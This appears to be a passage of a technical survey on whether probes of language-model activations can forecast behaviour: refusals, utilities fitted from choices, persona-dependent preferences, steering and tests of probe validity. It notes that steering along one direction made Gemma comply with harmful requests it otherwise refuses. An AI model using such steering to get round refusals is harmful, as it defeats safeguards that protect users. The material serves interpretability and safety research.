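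Yin and colleagues interpret the high score as an intention to refuse that the model later suppresses. But the score may show only that the model recognises harm, because the probe was trained on refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to ordinary chat. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal can be read at different positions in the prompt.

### Asking the model

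Language models were poor at estimating the length of their replies, but they are much better at predicting their refusals. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested four models on 300 requests about sensitive topics, each with two paraphrases. Each model first predicted whether it would refuse and rated its confidence from 1 to 5, then received the request in a new conversation. The table shows how often the predictions were right, grouping requests by how often the model refused their different wordings.

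| Model | All requests | Nearly always answered | Usually answered | Usually refused | Nearly always refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95.7% | 98.8% | 77.8% | 78.8% | 96.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.0% | 93.8% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9% | 96.4% | 66.0% | 69.1% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80.0% | 68.7% | 55.6% | 66.7% | 98.9% |

Llama's low accuracy comes mainly from predicting refusal too often. Gondil measured how well each model separated the two outcomes, regardless of any such bias:

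d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A hit is a refusal that the model predicted, a false alarm is a predicted refusal that didn't happen, and z is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Llama's d′ was 3.29 and GPT-5.2's was 2.40, so Llama was better at separating prompts it would refuse from prompts it would answer, and it might predict well with a stricter threshold. Llama's stated confidence was little help, since even its most confident predictions were right only 76.3 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its highest confidence rating to 85 percent of its predictions, and 98.3 percent of those were right.

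Accuracy also depends heavily on what counts as a refusal. The figures above include partial refusals, where the model declines one part of a request and helps with another. When Gondil counted only full refusals, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 88.9 to 56.8 percent, while Llama's hardly changed because Llama rarely gives partial refusals.

Gondil sampled one reply to each of three wordings of a request, so the measured refusal rate could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent. The paper found almost no requests that a model refused between 40 and 60 percent of the time, but this doesn't establish its conclusion that the models' behaviour is rarely ambiguous. Finding ambiguous requests would take many replies to the same wording.

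A model doesn't need access to its own internal state to make these predictions. Gondil sorted the requests into five levels of harm, with a third of them at the middle level and a sixth at each of the others. The models refused 0.3 percent of the requests at the middle level and 57 percent at the level above. If they answered everything at the two lowest levels and refused everything at the highest, a rule that predicts refusal for the top two levels would be right about 93 percent of the time. That matches or beats the accuracy of three of the four models. Gondil didn't test a separate model that reads only the requests. Such a test would show whether a model has any advantage in predicting its own refusals.

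## Can a model's preferences be decoded from its activations?

A preference shows only when a model has to choose between two options, often two it would accept on their own, whereas a refusal concerns a single request. Economists call preferences inferred from such choices revealed preferences, and researchers have applied this method to language models. They record many choices, use them to compute one number for each option, and test whether a probe can predict that number from the model's activations.

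### From choices to utilities

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) developed the approach in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a fall in global poverty. They showed a model two at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair in both orders because the order can affect the answer.

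They then fitted a number called a utility to each outcome. Their statistical model, named after the psychologist Thurstone, assumes that the utility of an option x varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and that the option with the higher value at that moment wins:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns a gap of 0 into a probability of 50 percent and a gap of 1 into 84 percent.

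Suppose a model can write a story, solve an algebra problem or draft a phishing email, and every variance is 0.5, so the square root equals 1. In 100 trials of each pairing, the model picks the story over the algebra 76 times and the algebra over the email 84 times. These results put the story 0.7 above the algebra and the algebra 1.0 above the email. Only the gaps matter, so we can set the email at 0, the algebra at 1.0 and the story at 1.7. The formula then predicts that the model will pick the story over the email Φ(1.7), or 96 percent, of the time. If it picked the story only half the time, no set of utilities could fit all three results well. A good fit therefore means the choices are consistent with one another. It also lets researchers estimate a whole ranking from a fraction of the possible comparisons, which matters because 500 outcomes make 124,750 pairs.

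Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models and found that a utility function fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. They also trained linear probes to predict the utility of an outcome from a model's activations as it read that outcome alone. In larger models, the predicted utilities explained choices nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the choices. The researchers concluded that the models have value systems, some of them disturbing. By their calculation, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

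### Are the utilities values?

The finding about lives depends on which answers the model is allowed to give. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in 11 countries on a rating scale. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral midpoint, it chose "no preference" in every comparison. Other models also often decline to choose when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal" or "depends" when stating their preferences, and they did so between 48.2 and 100 percent of the time.

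A model may have learned to say that all lives are equal and still favor some lives over others when forced to choose, so a neutral answer does not prove that it has no leaning. But forecasts based on the utilities cover only situations where the model has to choose.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether utilities also predict how hard a model works. For seven models, they fitted utilities to choices about lives saved in different groups and about government policies. The utilities predicted choices left out of the fitting with 94.4 percent accuracy on average. The researchers then asked the models for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the work won a competition. Judges who did not see the promise compared work done for an outcome the model ranked high with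 work done for one it ranked low. Work for the high-ranked outcome won 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

The judges could detect differences in effort, since adding a plea to do well made the work win 76.8 percent of comparisons. The promised outcome also had some effect, since work for a plainly harmful cause won only 40.5 percent of comparisons against work with no cause attached. These results undermine treating the utilities as goals that the model pursues elsewhere, though not using them to forecast choices.

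### An early preference probe

Researchers had tried to read preferences from activations before anyone fitted utilities on this scale. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, asked models which of two words was more positive and recorded the activations h(a) and h(b) at the two words. Their probe learns one direction θ and compares the two scores:

P(a over b) = σ(θ · h(a) − θ · h(b))

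This is the Bradley-Terry model, which is closely related to Thurstone's but uses the logistic function σ in place of Φ. The score θ · h acts as a utility computed directly from the activation, so the probe fits utilities and decodes them in one step. The probe's accuracy, averaged over layers, ranged from 73 to 100 percent across 13 models and three kinds of harmless pairs (actions, emotions and numbers).

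Tang and colleagues then applied the trained probes to pairs that the models declined to rank, such as countries and religions. In Mistral, an open model with seven billion parameters, the probe ranked Europe above Africa and Christianity above Judaism. These rankings can't be checked against the model's choices, because it made none. A probe trained on emotions shows that the activations for one country are more similar to those for pleasant words than another country's are. This association may or may not affect what the model does.

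### Predicting which task a model will choose

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, offered a model two tasks and had it choose which one to complete, a choice that researchers can check. They used Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, with a pool of 6,000 tasks that included real user requests, simple instructions, competition mathematics, harmful requests and prompts that set two values against each other. They fitted one utility per task from the choices, as in the three-task example.

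The probe takes the model's activation at the end of a prompt that contains a single task, rather than a pair, and predicts that task's utility as a weighted sum, w · x + b. Gilg and colleagues used 4,000 tasks to fit the probe, 1,000 to set the penalty on its weights and 1,000 to test it. They then repeated the process, each time leaving one of 14 topics, such as coding or fiction, out of the training data.

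| Model | Correlation with utilities of new tasks | Correlation on a topic absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.867 | 0.834 |
| Qwen-3.5-122B | 0.943 | 0.872 |

A task's wording alone reveals a good deal about whether a model will like it, so a second probe was trained on the output of a separate text encoder that had read the same tasks. The probes on both models' activations predicted preferences better than this one did, and their advantage was larger on topics absent from training. But the wording still accounts for much of the prediction. In Gemma, a probe on layer 2, where the network has done very little processing, reaches a correlation of about 0.6.

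Directions other than w also predict utilities. When the researchers removed w from Gemma's activations and trained a new probe on what remained, the new probe did almost as well on familiar topics, but its accuracy on unseen topics fell sharply. These other directions seem to track features that matter only within a topic.

The probe also responds to things that are not tasks. In both models, it scores true statements higher than false ones, although it was not trained on judgements of truth. Gilg and colleagues therefore describe w as an evaluative direction, meaning it represents how good something is from the model's current standpoint.

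### Does the direction control the choice?

To test this, the researchers put two tasks in one prompt, then added w to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracted it from those on the other's. At layer 23 of Gemma, the chance that the model chose a given task rose from about 1 percent with the strongest push against it to about 99 percent with the strongest push towards it. The pushes were at most 6 percent of an activation's typical length, and pushes of the same size in random directions had no effect. They chose the 6 percent limit after seeing the results, so the exact figures at the two extremes are exploratory. Pushes of similar strength along w also made Gemma comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, so the direction affects more than the choice between tasks.

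Steering cannot show whether Gemma normally relies on w, and a removal test suggests it mostly does not. When the researchers deleted w from the activations at every token, Gemma made the same choice as before in 98 to 99 percent of pairs. Deleting a random direction disturbed the choices more. The researchers suggest that the choice depends on many directions at once, or that deleting one of several thousand is too small a change to matter.

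Patching gives better evidence that the choice exists before the reply. The researchers gave Gemma the same two tasks in the opposite order, saved the activations at the end of the user's turn, and inserted them into the original run. This reversed Gemma's choice in 57 percent of 9,611 cases. In a smaller set of cases, the patch worked 84 percent of the time, and it still worked 31 percent of the time after the researchers replaced both tasks with unrelated ones. The activations at this position therefore partly encode a place in the list, such as "the second one". The rest of the effect depends on which tasks are in the prompt.

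Steering has not yet carried over to the larger model, Qwen. In a pilot on ten pairs, Qwen's probe predicted utilities slightly better than Gemma's did, but steering changed Qwen's choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma. Steering up to 40 times more strongly did not help. Qwen sends different tokens through different parts of the network, which may make it less sensitive to a change along one direction.

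### The evil persona

A model's choices change when the prompt gives it a character to play. Gilg and colleagues trained their main probe on Gemma's default behaviour as a helpful assistant, then told the model that it was a man who enjoys cruelty and finds constructive work disgusting. Its preferences changed as expected. The informative test is whether the probe's readings changed with them.

Researchers paired each of 500 harmful requests with a harmless request on the same topic, and inserted a reply to each that did what the user asked. They then took the probe's score at the end of each reply and subtracted the harmless score from the harmful one.

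| Reader | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Probe on the text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

The probe on Gemma's activations switched from rating harmless replies higher to rating harmful ones higher. The text encoder was given the same conversations, including the persona's instructions, but its gap between harmless and harmful replies shrank by about two-thirds without reversing. A different persona, an AI that claims to have experiences, also narrowed the gap in Gemma's activations without reversing it, so playing a character is not enough to cause the reversal.

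The reversal is narrower than this comparison suggests, since it appears only in Gemma and only after a reply is in place. At the end of the user's prompt, where a forecast would have to be made, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank in both models but did not change sign.

The probe does track smaller changes in taste in both models. When the prompt includes "you adore cheese", the probe's scores for tasks about cheese rise along with the model's tendency to choose them, with a correlation of about 0.95 between the changes. In another test, the researchers changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography so that the character either loved or hated a subject. Out of 50 tasks, the one about that subject had the largest change in probe score in 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. These tests show that the probe follows the model's preferences, but not that it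 provides information beyond what is in the prompt, since anyone reading the prompt could match the new sentence to the task.

### Whose preference does the probe read?

Gilg and colleagues tested whether a probe trained on the assistant could predict the choices of six other personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a contrarian. The probe would be useless for these personas if each represented its preferences in its own way. If the probe had learned only the assistant's preferences, it would predict a persona's choices only as far as the two agree. The baseline for each persona was therefore the correlation between the assistant's utilities and the persona's, which they compared with the correlation between the probe's predictions and the persona's utilities.

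The probe did better than the baseline for all six. The evil persona's utilities correlate at −0.146 with the assistant's, since the two have roughly unrelated or opposite preferences, while the probe's predictions correlate at +0.243 with the evil persona's utilities. The probe's correlation has the right sign but is weak, accounting for about 6 percent of the variation in those utilities.

Beating the baseline is less conclusive than it looks, however. The probe reproduces the assistant's utilities imperfectly, and its errors could happen to favour the evil persona. If a set of scores has correlation r₁ with the assistant's utilities, and the assistant's utilities have correlation r₂ with the persona's, then the scores' correlation with the persona's utilities can be as high as

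r₁r₂ + √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

With r₁ = 0.867 and r₂ = −0.146, this comes to 0.37. Scores that did not depend on the persona at all could therefore reach 0.243 in principle, for example if the probe mainly detected preferences that both characters share. One could test this directly by computing the probe's scores without the persona's instructions and seeing whether they predict the evil persona's choices any worse.

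Steering provides separate evidence that the personas share some internal representation of preference. Pushing activations along the assistant's direction changed how often all six personas chose a given task, on average from about 5 to 95 percent. It could make the evil persona choose a harmless task, so the direction does not just strengthen obedience to the persona's instructions.

A probe's predictions also partly reflect the preferences of the persona it was trained on, even when the model is playing a different one. Gilg and colleagues trained probes on each non-default persona and applied them to the others. On average, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the utilities of the training persona, but only at 0.43 with those of the persona the model was playing. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same total of 2,000 tasks, raised the average correlation with an unseen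 persona from 0.49 to 0.71.

The researchers found that probes trained on different characters did not all lean towards the same underlying preferences. Once they had accounted for the persona used in training and the persona the model was playing, the probes' predictions resembled the assistant's preferences about as much as those of several other characters. This is evidence against the popular view that every character is a mask over a single agent with its own preferences, since the probes should then all lean towards that agent's preferences, most plausibly the assistant's.

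The probe is therefore best described as reading the preference of whichever character the prompt has set up, mixed with that of the character it was trained on. Calling this "the model's preference" omits the character, which the result depends on. This description may also hold only for characters created by a prompt. When the researchers retrained Qwen to behave like a sadist, the assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the assistant's. On a much smaller Llama model, the assistant's probe beat the baseline for all 11 retrained characters. The two experiments differ in model, size and kind of training, so the cause of the disagreement is unknown.

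### Probes for cultural values

In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) applied probes to broader values. They wrote 224 short dilemmas, each with two acceptable options, along two axes that sociologists use to compare countries. One axis runs from obedience to personal freedom ("emancipative" values) and the other from sacred to secular values. A model's score is the share of dilemmas in which it picks the emancipative or secular option.

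Probes trained on four open models, using 60 dilemmas per axis, predicted which option the model chose with 68 to 97 percent accuracy. These accuracies mean little without the baseline of always guessing the model's more common choice.

| Model | Obedient–emancipative: probe | Baseline | Sacred–secular: probe | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96.7% | 90.0% | 93.3% | 63.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.3% | 51.7% | 71.7% | 55.0% |
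| a-vibe | 78.3% | 55.0% | 71.7% | 51.7% |
| T-lite | 95.0% | 63.3% | 93.3% | 53.3% |

Gemma's probe on the first axis has the highest accuracy in the table, 96.7 percent, but this is the least impressive result because Gemma chose the same side in 54 of the 60 dilemmas. The probe forecast 58 choices correctly, only four more than a constant guess would. T-lite's probe on the second axis got 56 right where a constant guess gets 32, a much larger gain.

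Didenko and colleagues also picked the best layer for each probe using the same data they used to report its accuracy. With 60 evenly split dilemmas, chance can move an accuracy by about 6 points either way, and the best of about three dozen layers could beat the baseline by more than that. Qwen3-8B's margins of about 17 points over the baseline are therefore much less reliable than T-lite's 32 and 40.

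The probes may also detect the model's habit of picking the second option rather than its values. In the 141 dilemmas where the researchers could tell which option was the emancipative or secular one, it came second 129 times, and they kept the order fixed in their main runs. Cox and colleagues avoided this risk by shuffling their answer options.

Their steering results raise the same suspicion. Adding the direction between the two kinds of choice reversed 50 to 100 percent of a model's answers, but in three of the four models it worked as well at the first layer, before the network had processed the dilemma, as at any later layer. A change that works that early probably affects the choice of answer in general. The researchers accept that their results do not show that the signal governs the model's ordinary choices.

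The behaviour that such a probe would have to predict also depends on the model's role. Twenty models chose the emancipative or secular option an average of 80 percent of the time when judging someone else's conduct and 57 percent when acting on a person's behalf. Some models barely changed between roles, while a-vibe's score on the sacred–secular axis moved by half the scale.

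## Does the probe read a decision or only the question?

A language model's activations on a prompt depend only on the prompt and the model's weights, so once the weights are fixed, anything a probe detects in them follows from the text. A probe can forecast the model's decision accurately because the model has already computed its choice, or because a visible feature of the prompt, such as its subject, predicts what the model usually does, so high accuracy alone does not show that the probe reads a decision.

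### What an activation can add to the text

Information theory makes this exact. Let S be the prompt, h an activation on it and D the model's decision. The data-processing inequality says that processing a signal cannot add information to it, so the mutual information obeys

I(D; h) ≤ I(D; S)

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that if every sentence produces different activations, the activations determine the sentence and so contain as much information as it does. They assumed this uniqueness for BERT, an earlier language model. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in the kind of transformer current language models use, different prompts give different activations at the last token, except for a vanishingly small set of weights that ordinary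 training does not reach. They also found no two prompts with the same activation in billions of comparisons on six models.

In principle, then, the activation contains exactly as much information about the decision as the prompt does. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train. That advice is a problem for forecasting, because a powerful enough probe could compute the model's decision from the activations even if the model had not yet computed it. An activation can still make the decision easy to extract. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction matters, but say it is hard to define.

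### A harm detector that forecasts refusals

Suppose a model receives 500 harmful and 500 harmless requests and responds as follows.

| Request | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 450 | 50 |
| Harmless | 25 | 475 |

Suppose a probe detects only whether a request is harmful, and predicts a refusal whenever it detects harm. It would be right on 450 + 475 = 925 prompts, or 92.5 percent, with an AUROC of 0.93. Always predicting that the model will answer would be right 52.5 percent of the time, so the harm detector appears to predict the model's decisions very well.

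A harm detector gets 925 of the 1,000 prompts right, or 92.5 percent. It is wrong on the other 75, the exceptions, which are the only prompts where a decision detector would predict something different. A decision detector with a 7.5 percent error rate on every kind of prompt would also score 92.5 percent overall, but it would get about 69 of the 75 exceptions right.

Even the exceptions are not conclusive, because some harmful requests are milder than others. If the 50 harmful requests that the model answers are the mildest, a detector that measures how harmful a request is could pick out many of them without any information about the model's decision.

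### Tests that separate the two

The simplest test compares the probe with always guessing the most common behaviour. If the probe does better, its score isn't just the result of a lopsided dataset. Comparing the probe with a predictor that sees only the text is a stronger test, but it rules out only the text features that predictor can detect. Jung and colleagues point out that although their story probes outperform text embeddings, this does not show that the text lacks the information.

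The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) uses a probe to forecast whether a model's answers to a group of related physics questions are sensitive to a misleading shortcut. The probe's AUROC was 0.76, 0.11 higher than that of a classifier based on word frequencies. But a simple predictor fitted to the model's uncertainty reached 0.727, and with only 135 groups of questions, the difference from the probe was well within the margin of error.

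A smaller model can also serve as the text reader. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) gave the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 100 requests that involved a conflict of values, and it asked a clarifying question in 42 cases. A linear probe on the last prompt token predicted whether it would ask with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.866. The same kind of probe on a 1-billion-parameter Llama, which had played no part in producing the replies, reached 0.72. The small model's probe therefore achieved most of the larger model's advantage over guessing, probably because the requests that led to questions were more ambiguous. The remaining difference could come from a decision, or from the larger model's better reading of the ambiguity.

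The study then deleted the direction between the two kinds of reply from every layer. The number of clarifying questions fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the data and from 23 to 5 in the other. Deleting a random direction made almost no difference. The model clearly uses the information in this direction, but the result doesn't show that the information is a decision. If the direction represents ambiguity, and the model asks questions because a request is ambiguous, deleting it would also reduce the number of questions.

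Control tasks test whether a probe is learning the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the labels. They call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real task and its accuracy on the control selectivity.

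| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the neural network can memorise almost anything, so its success is weaker evidence about the activations. Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising is part of knowing a language and that the test favours probes that are bad at memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task fell substantially when the activations came from a network with random weights. A control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

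A bigger problem for forecasting is that the harm detector would pass this test. Harmfulness is easy to extract from the activations, so a simple probe could detect it and still fail to learn random labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapted the method to a similar confound. Its probes predicted success or failure from activations at many positions, and a probe could have scored well by recognising the position and predicting its usual success rate. The study therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled within each position, which kept each position's success rate the same. The real probes beat the controls by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on another.

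The equivalent control for refusals shuffles the "refused" and "answered" labels among the 500 harmful prompts, and separately among the 500 harmless ones. A probe that detects only harm scores 92.5 percent on both the real and the shuffled labels, so its selectivity is zero.

Researchers can also look at cases where the model departs from the expected response, which are common in tool use. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, counted a question as needing a tool if the model failed it at least once in ten attempts without one. Across four models, the model either called a tool it didn't need or failed to call one it needed on 26.5 to 54 percent of arithmetic questions and 30.8 to 41.8 percent of factual ones. Qwen3-8B called a calculator for 1,526 of 4,000 arithmetic questions that it could answer reliably by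 itself, while the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 went without one on 1,559 that it couldn't.

Cheng and colleagues trained one probe to detect need and another to predict the call. Both often worked, and at the last token in late layers their directions were nearly at right angles. The angle is weak evidence, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles anyway. Cases where the need and the call don't match are more informative, because a probe for need would predict the call badly on them.

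Another approach changes the model's choice while keeping the text almost the same, so most features of the wording cannot explain a change in the probe's forecast. Gilg and colleagues did this with an evil persona, though it reversed the probe's ranking in only one of their two models. *Why2Speak* kept the text the same and changed the model, so differences in the prompts cannot explain why the early probe did so much better on the version trained to choose immediately.

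Shuffling the answer options rules out a probe that detects a preference for one letter or position, but the probe could still be detecting the correct answer instead of the model's. Researchers therefore also need to check what it predicts when the model is wrong. In Cox and colleagues' results, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 got 81.2 percent of the social-acceptability questions right. If its errors fell evenly on "yes" and "no", a perfect detector of the correct answer would predict Gemma's answers with an AUROC of about 0.81. The actual probe scored 0.996, so it must have predicted most of Gemma's mistakes as well. However, a predictor trained on the questions' text might have learned the same mistakes.

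### How the earlier studies fare

Few of the probes described so far passed more than two or three of these tests.

- Jenner and colleagues' chess probe passed a random-weights control, but their puzzles included no cases where Leela played the wrong move.
- Jung and colleagues' story probes reliably beat a text-only predictor only for the next event.
- Cox and colleagues' probes passed the tests of answer order and wrong answers, but faced no text-only predictor.
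- The attention probe in *Reasoning Theater* passed a random-label control, but the text monitor it outperformed had instructions not to solve the question.
- Afzal and colleagues beat a text classifier that read only the generated tokens, which leaves open whether the question itself reveals that the model will fail.
- David's probe still beat guessing within each difficulty level.
- Esakkiraja and colleagues report no text-only baseline, and in one of their benchmarks the requests that matched a tool and those that didn't came from separate collections, which a probe could learn to tell apart.
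- Wu and colleagues' probe beat shuffled labels on one benchmark, but on another a text encoder did about as well as their activations.
- *Why2Speak* compared its probes with text, with shuffled labels and within groups of similar conversations, and found no clear early decision in the reasoning model.
- Zhao and colleagues examined the exceptions, where activations at the end of the prompt tended to match the behaviour.
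- Kazei's probe beat four text-only classifiers on two of three models.
- Chan and colleagues used only harmful requests, which rules out a simple harm detector, but their probe's lead over text classifiers depended on the measure.
- Gilg and colleagues randomised the order of the tasks and beat a text encoder, even on topics left out of training.
- Didenko and colleagues kept the order of the options fixed, and one of their probes barely beat a constant guess.

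### A 95 percent result that fell to 65

A probe's score can also come from the layout of the test rather than from the question or the decision. The third version of *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) documents this and withdraws the main results of the first version. The study concerns which of two replies a person preferred, not which one the model would choose, but it uses the same kind of pairwise comparison as the preference probes.

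The model is Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a looped transformer that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. The data are conversations collected by Anthropic in which a person chose between two final replies. In the first version, a small neural network called the evaluator picked the preferred reply from Ouro's activations 95.2 percent of the time. A linear probe on the difference between the two replies' activations picked it 84.5 percent of the time, and a probe that judged one reply at a time was right 21.75 percent of the time. Kirin concluded that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies rather than as a property of each.

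| Readout | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | 95.2% | 63.9% | 64.7% |
| Linear probe on the difference | 84.5% | 56.5% | 61.5% |
| Linear probe on one reply | 21.75% | 54.2% | 54.9% |

The evaluator failed because of the order of the replies. Kirin had trained it with the order shuffled but tested it with the preferred reply always first. In a rerun, the evaluator was right 94.9 percent of the time when the preferred reply came first and 19.2 percent when it came second. In 75.8 percent of pairs, it picked the first reply in both orders.

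Let s(c, r) be the score with the preferred reply c before the rejected reply r, where a positive score picks the first one. Scoring both orders splits the result into two parts:

content = ½ [s(c, r) − s(r, c)],  order = ½ [s(c, r) + s(r, c)]

Suppose a pair scores +0.9 with the preferred reply first and +1.6 with it second. The original test counts this pair as correct because 0.9 is positive. But the content part of the score is −0.35, so the evaluator leans towards the rejected reply, and an order part of +1.25 hides this. Across the real test pairs, the order part averaged +1.26, and counting only the content part gives an accuracy of 64.7 percent.

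Kirin had checked for order effects in the first version by swapping the replies in 100 pairs, but this check could not detect a constant preference for the first reply. The scores in the two orders had a correlation of −0.94, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change a correlation. The preference also made accuracy appear to fall during training. The first version reported that accuracy peaked after the second pass through the data and then fell to 62.4 percent, and it credited the learning-rate schedule with stopping training in time. When the pairs were scored in both orders, accuracy stayed between 63.7 and 65.3 percent throughout.

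The linear probes failed because the training and test data overlapped. Kirin had made two examples from each pair, the difference between the replies and the same difference with its sign reversed. The examples were then split at random between training and testing, so many test examples were negatives of training examples, and a probe that had fitted the originals got them right automatically. For the probe on single replies, 74 percent of test replies had a partner in the training data with the same conversation and the opposite label. The probe tended to give the test reply its partner's label, so it scored below chance. Keeping each pair entirely in the training data or entirely in the test data removes both errors.

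The second version fixed these problems but cut long conversations after 384 tokens, which could remove the final reply, the only part that differs between the two texts in a pair. After the cut, 649 of the 8,000 test pairs were identical, some of them even before it, and the scoring rule counted them all as errors. Keeping the end of each conversation instead and giving half credit for ties raised the linear probe's score from 56.5 to 60.6 percent on activations from all four loops. The 61.5 percent in the table uses only the last loop.

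The remaining signal is weak, but the linear probe beats a rule that always picks the longer reply, which is right 51.8 percent of the time. The evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison did not hold up. A small network that reads both replies together was right 0.7 percentage points more often than one that scores each separately (95 percent interval 0.0 to 1.4), which counts as unresolved under the rule Kirin fixed in advance. Kirin did not compare the probes with a strong text-only predictor, so much of the remaining signal might be available from the replies' wording.

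### There may be no separate decision yet

These tests assume that the activations contain a decision separate from the features of the question, but that decision may not exist until late in the computation. Cox and colleagues' direction, for example, seemed to represent plausibility in general rather than an answer.

*Why2Speak* gives some evidence of a late decision. There were five kinds of moments when the model ought to speak, such as when there was a factual error to correct or a concept to define. Before the reasoning, a probe identified the kind with a balanced accuracy of 0.506, compared with about 0.29 for probes trained on shuffled labels. By the end of the reasoning, this had fallen to 0.335, while the choice between speaking and staying silent had become almost perfectly decodable. The activations seem to encode the situation first and the action later. However, the early result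 came from three-line excerpts. On full conversations, the probe found a modest early signal of the choice beyond what the text revealed.

A probe can also rely on a mixture of features, some that affect the model's answer and some that don't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the activations just before a model's answer into sparse features. It ranked them by how much a probe relied on them, and separately by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The two rankings overlapped only weakly. Removing the features that ranked high on both flipped the model's answer much more often than removing the same number of random features. Removing those that ranked high only for the probe changed the probe's forecast but not the model's answer.

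If a model refuses most harmful requests because it detects harm, a probe that detects harm picks up a real step in the refusal. Whether to call that step the decision is partly a matter of definition, but the two differ when the model detects harm and answers anyway. Such cases are rare in well-behaved models. At the rates in the refusal example, testing a probe on 500 exceptions would require about 6,700 prompts.

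## What limits prediction when outputs are sampled?

Even a probe that detects exactly what drives a model's decision will make mistakes if the model samples its output, because the model can decide differently across runs of the same prompt.

### A ceiling on accuracy

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a prompt with probability p. A forecast made at the end of the prompt cannot depend on which answer the program will later sample. If the probe forecasts "yes" with probability q (for an ordinary probe, q is 0 or 1), its chance of being right is

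qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

This is a weighted average of p and 1 − p, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. Averaging over all the test prompts gives the ceiling:

best possible accuracy = average of max(p, 1 − p)

If p is 0.95 on 60 percent of prompts and 0.6 on the other 40 percent, the ceiling on a probe's average accuracy is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.81.

In this example the model is more likely to answer "yes" than "no" on every prompt, so always guessing "yes" is 81 percent accurate, the same as the perfect probe. Unlike the constant guess, the perfect probe distinguishes prompts with p = 0.95 from those with p = 0.6, which raises its AUROC. But even ranking every 0.95 prompt above every 0.6 prompt gives an AUROC of only 0.77, because some of the "no" answers come from the 0.95 prompts.

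The target should therefore be the probability p rather than a single decision. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) use such a target, the chance that another run on the same prompt gives the same answer. They estimated it by running a model ten times per prompt, which is a rough measure, with a standard error of 0.16 when p is 0.5. They then trained a copy of the model to predict this chance from one finished run, including its reasoning. The copy did better than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did from the same text, and its predictions got worse when they left out the reasoning.

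### How much refusals vary

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured this variation for refusals. Four open models replied 20 times to each of 876 harmful requests, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Another language model labelled every reply as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28 percent of the requests got replies with different labels.

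Larsen also reports the share of replies that have the most common label for their prompt. Averaged over prompts, this share estimates the ceiling on accuracy, because the best possible forecast always names the prompt's most common label. The table compares this estimate with the accuracy of always forecasting a refusal.

| Model | Always forecasting refusal | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 78.5% | 96.5% |
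| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.3% | 94.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.3% | 93.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 92.5% | 93.8% |

On Qwen 3, a perfect probe could beat always guessing the same label by only 1.3 points. Such ceilings on accuracy are approximate because, with 20 replies per prompt, the measured share of the most common label tends to be too high, while inconsistent labelling lowers it.

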